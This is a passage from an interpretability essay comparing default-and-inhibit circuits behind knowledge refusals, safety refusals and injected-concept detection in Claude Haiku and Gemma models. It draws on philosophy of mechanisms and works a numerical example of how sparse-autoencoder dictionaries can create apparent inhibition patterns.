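The two defaults seem to have different sources. Haiku's seems to depend partly on the dialogue format, but Gemma's default "no" doesn't seem to need the standard format. Gemma still made no false reports of an injection when the researchers swapped or removed the dialogue roles, though it did when they put the question in a story or a conversation between named characters. However, the researchers measured Gemma's replies rather than its gates in this test.

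### The case for shared wiring

Haiku's knowledge refusals and Gemma's default "no" concern different subjects and occur in models from different developers. Yet in both, a negative response seems to be active without specific evidence, and other features suppress it. Similar training pressure could produce both circuits even if they share no parts.

The main weakness is that there are only two cases, because Haiku's "unknown name" features belong to the same circuit as its "can't answer" features. The evidence for a suppressed default is also weaker in Haiku than in Gemma.

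Inhibition alone is a weak similarity between Haiku's circuit and Gemma's, because it is common in Haiku. Lindsey and colleagues often found late features that are active just before a particular word but make that word less likely. One such feature lowers the probability of "Austin" when it is the likely next word. The researchers suspect that these features regulate the model's confidence, but aren't sure. The more useful similarity between the two circuits is that the inhibited response seems to be active by default.

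### The case for look-alikes

Safety refusals are the best example. In Haiku they begin much like knowledge refusals, but a harm signal seems to trigger them.

Even refusals of one harmful request can have different causes. In one example, Haiku began to explain how to make a bomb, then stopped after a sentence and continued with "However, I cannot". Features for harmful requests and features for the start of a new sentence together promoted "However". Another group of refusal features suppressed "However" and promoted "I" instead. When Lindsey and colleagues set the new-sentence features to zero and froze attention, Haiku mostly refused directly.

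However, the look-alike interpretation depends partly on a lack of evidence. If researchers found a signal of harmlessness that suppresses a default refusal, safety refusal could count as sharing the wiring pattern rather than as a look-alike.

### Whether the question is merely verbal

Philosophers of science have a similar problem with classifying mechanisms. One influential theory holds that members of a natural category, such as a disease, have similar properties because a common mechanism produces those properties. On this theory, scientists should split a category that involves two mechanisms and merge two categories that share one. Onishi and Serpico (2021), in *Homeostatic Property Cluster Theory without Homeostatic Mechanisms*, give the example of schizophrenia, which should become two disorders if two kinds of mechanism underlie it.

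This only works if there is an objective way to tell when two mechanisms are of the same type. Craver (2009) argues in *Mechanisms and natural kinds* that there isn't, because the decision always depends partly on human interests.

Whether these circuits count as one mechanism depends partly on how much detail we include. If we describe a circuit only as a brake and something that releases it, Haiku's knowledge refusals, Gemma's default "no" and the lactose genes all have the same mechanism, but this description hides real differences. A very detailed description would "make each particular mechanism a kind unto itself", in Craver's words as quoted by *In Response to Craver* (2016). If we list every active feature, even Haiku's refusals about Michael Batkin and Josh Batson might count as different mechanisms.

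*Mechanisms, Types, and Abstractions* (Overton, 2011) proposes that a mechanism is an abstraction, like a directed graph that relates types of things and types of activity. This fits the idea of shared wiring well, but we must still decide how broad the types should be. Two graphs match if a node can stand for any inhibitor, but not if it can stand only for "features for known answers".

Causes and mechanisms also don't always match one to one. Onishi and Serpico describe cases where several causes lead to one mechanism, which then produces the symptoms. Knowledge and safety refusals may be like this, if missing knowledge and harm both activate a shared mechanism for declining. They would then count as two kinds of refusal to someone studying the causes, but as one to someone studying the shared mechanism.

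The boundaries of a mechanism also depend on what we want to explain. Haiku's sports features belong to the mechanism if we ask why it guessed "Chess", but they matter much less if we ask why it stopped declining to answer.

Finding two components behind a behaviour does not always mean that it should be split into two behaviours. *Dissociable Realization and Kind Splitting* (2004), an earlier paper by Craver, examines the limits of that inference in neuroscience. Dialogue features and "unknown name" features both contribute to Haiku's refusal about Batkin, but treating the refusal as one behaviour may still be useful.

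Craver's argument implies that the question is partly about wording. Once we know how two circuits work, no further fact about the model settles whether to call them one mechanism. But the effects of disabling or amplifying a part don't depend on what we call the circuits, so researchers can still test whether amplifying the known-answer features weakens Haiku's safety refusals.

Our interests determine which of these facts matter. A developer who wants to reduce hallucinations without affecting safety refusals mainly needs to know whether the two circuits share parts. A researcher who wants to predict how a circuit might fail may only need to know its wiring. The developer and the researcher could reasonably classify the same two circuits differently while agreeing about every experimental result.

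### Whether the dictionary creates the pattern

A more technical objection is that the default-and-inhibit pattern comes from the dictionaries researchers use. Features in standard sparse autoencoders and transcoders can't have negative activations. If a model represents familiarity on a scale from "unknown" to "known", such a dictionary has to describe the "unknown" end either as an active "unknown" feature or as the absence of a "known" signal that would otherwise inhibit something.

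Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025), in *AbsTopK*, show that this is a general limitation of standard sparse autoencoders. They derive the common activation rules, including JumpReLU, from one step of an algorithm for finding sparse descriptions of data. Each rule follows from a penalty or limit on active features and a requirement that activations be non-negative. Because of this requirement, a dictionary can split a two-way concept into separate features, such as "male" and "female", or lose one side altogether.

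The alternative design keeps the activations furthest from zero, whether positive or negative. One resulting feature is positive for "man" and negative for "woman". In tests on four language models, the design outperformed two standard ones at reconstructing activations and on a set of probing and steering tasks.

A small example shows how this could mislead researchers who study refusals. Suppose a model stores familiarity as one number $s$, equal to 1 for a known name, −1 for an unfamiliar one and 0 when there is no evidence. It declines with strength

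$$r = \max(0, -s).$$

A standard dictionary could split $s$ into $K=\max(0,s)$ and $U=\max(0,-s)$. Since $s=K-U$, the same refusal becomes

$$r = \max(0,\; U-K).$$

An attribution graph could then contain an "unknown" feature that promotes refusal and a "known" feature that inhibits it, even though the model has only one signal.

The dictionary might also measure familiarity from a different zero point. Sparse autoencoders add a constant vector to their reconstructions, so a feature's zero needn't be the model's neutral state. Suppose the dictionary has one feature $K'=s+1$, which is zero for an unfamiliar name. Then

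$$r = \max(0,\; 1-K').$$

This looks exactly like a default-and-inhibit circuit, though nothing in the model has changed:

| Prompt | $s$ | $K$ | $U$ | $K'$ | $r$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known name | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| No evidence | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Unfamiliar name | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The objection is therefore right that feature labels and negative edges can't establish a default by themselves. In this example, the model doesn't decline in the row without evidence, so its refusal is a triggered response whichever dictionary researchers use.

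Interventions can give the wrong answer if researchers ignore what zero means for the variable they set. $K'$ is 0 for an unfamiliar name and 1 when there is no evidence. Setting it to 0 on a known name therefore makes the model decline, which can be mistaken for evidence of a default. Setting it to 1 leaves $r$ at zero, which correctly indicates that declining is not the default.

The Gemma 3 27B study largely avoids this problem because the researchers reset features to the values they had on trials without an injection, so its evidence for a default doesn't depend much on the dictionary's zero point. The objection is more serious for the Haiku interventions, which used large multiples of the features' normal activations.

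Some evidence doesn't involve a dictionary. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* took 1,000 pairs of concepts that Gemma detects relatively often and injected the difference between the two concepts in each direction. If detection depended on a single two-way scale, an injection that pushed Gemma towards "yes" in one direction should push it towards "no" in the other. But Gemma detected the injection in both directions for 23.3% of these pairs, compared with 3.2% of pairs of concepts that it usually misses.

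Gemma's mechanism must therefore be more complicated than reading a position on a single scale. This result is what we'd expect if different features detect different disturbances and all suppress the same default, but it doesn't show that the mechanism is inhibition.

The entity features in Gemma 2 2B also don't look like two ends of one scale. Removing the unknown-entity direction reduced refusals sharply, while adding the known-entity direction barely reduced them. If both directions lay on one scale, these changes should have similar effects. The comparison isn't conclusive because the two features are in different layers and the interventions weren't equally strong.

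A useful further test would be to train a dictionary on the same models that allows negative activations. If "known" and "unknown" merged into one feature with the same effects as the original pair, the two labels would probably describe one signal. It would then be a matter of wording whether "unknown" is active or "known" is absent, though whether the model declines without evidence would still be a factual question.

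### Why hallucination is a failure of the circuit

Hallucination isn't in the comparison table because it doesn't have a default or an inhibitor of its own. When Haiku answers the question about Michael Jordan correctly, the known-answer features help suppress the tendency to decline. Lindsey and colleagues explain the Karpathy error by the same suppression, except that the rest of the model then fails to supply a true answer.

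If Haiku guesses unless "can't answer" features suppress the guess, then its default is to answer, correctly or not, rather than to hallucinate in particular. Nothing in the known-answer circuit marks an answer as false, so the circuit can't control false answers as a separate response.

The lactose genes can fail in a similar way. IPTG, a synthetic compound that the lactose-digesting enzymes can't break down, binds to the repressor and makes it release the DNA. The cell then makes those enzymes even if there is no lactose. The usual regulatory circuit is enough to explain this, since it is responding to a misleading signal. Recognising Karpathy's name may have been a similarly misleading signal for Haiku's circuit.

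Calling this a failure assumes that the circuit has a purpose. Craver argues that without purposes there is no principle for dividing an organism into working parts, and the same might be true of a neural network. Haiku's developers trained it to answer when it has the information and to decline when it doesn't. By that standard, the circuit fails if it suppresses a refusal when Haiku can't name one of Karpathy's papers, even if every connection works as usual.

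Other hallucinations can have different causes, such as the weak connection between detection and refusal in Gemma 2 2B. Hallucinations are therefore partly look-alikes, because people group them by their false answers rather than by their causes.

A model may also decline a question it could have answered if the "known" signal is too weak. In Gemma 3 27B, the main gate stays more active for injected concepts with low detection rates, which suggests that the model misses some of them because the evidence doesn't suppress the default "no" enough.

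Gemma's false report of apples on "Trial 30" may be the closest counterpart to the Karpathy error. If the trial number suppressed the gates when nothing had been injected, the default "no" failed in the same way as Haiku's default refusal. Researchers could check this by measuring gate activity on that prompt.
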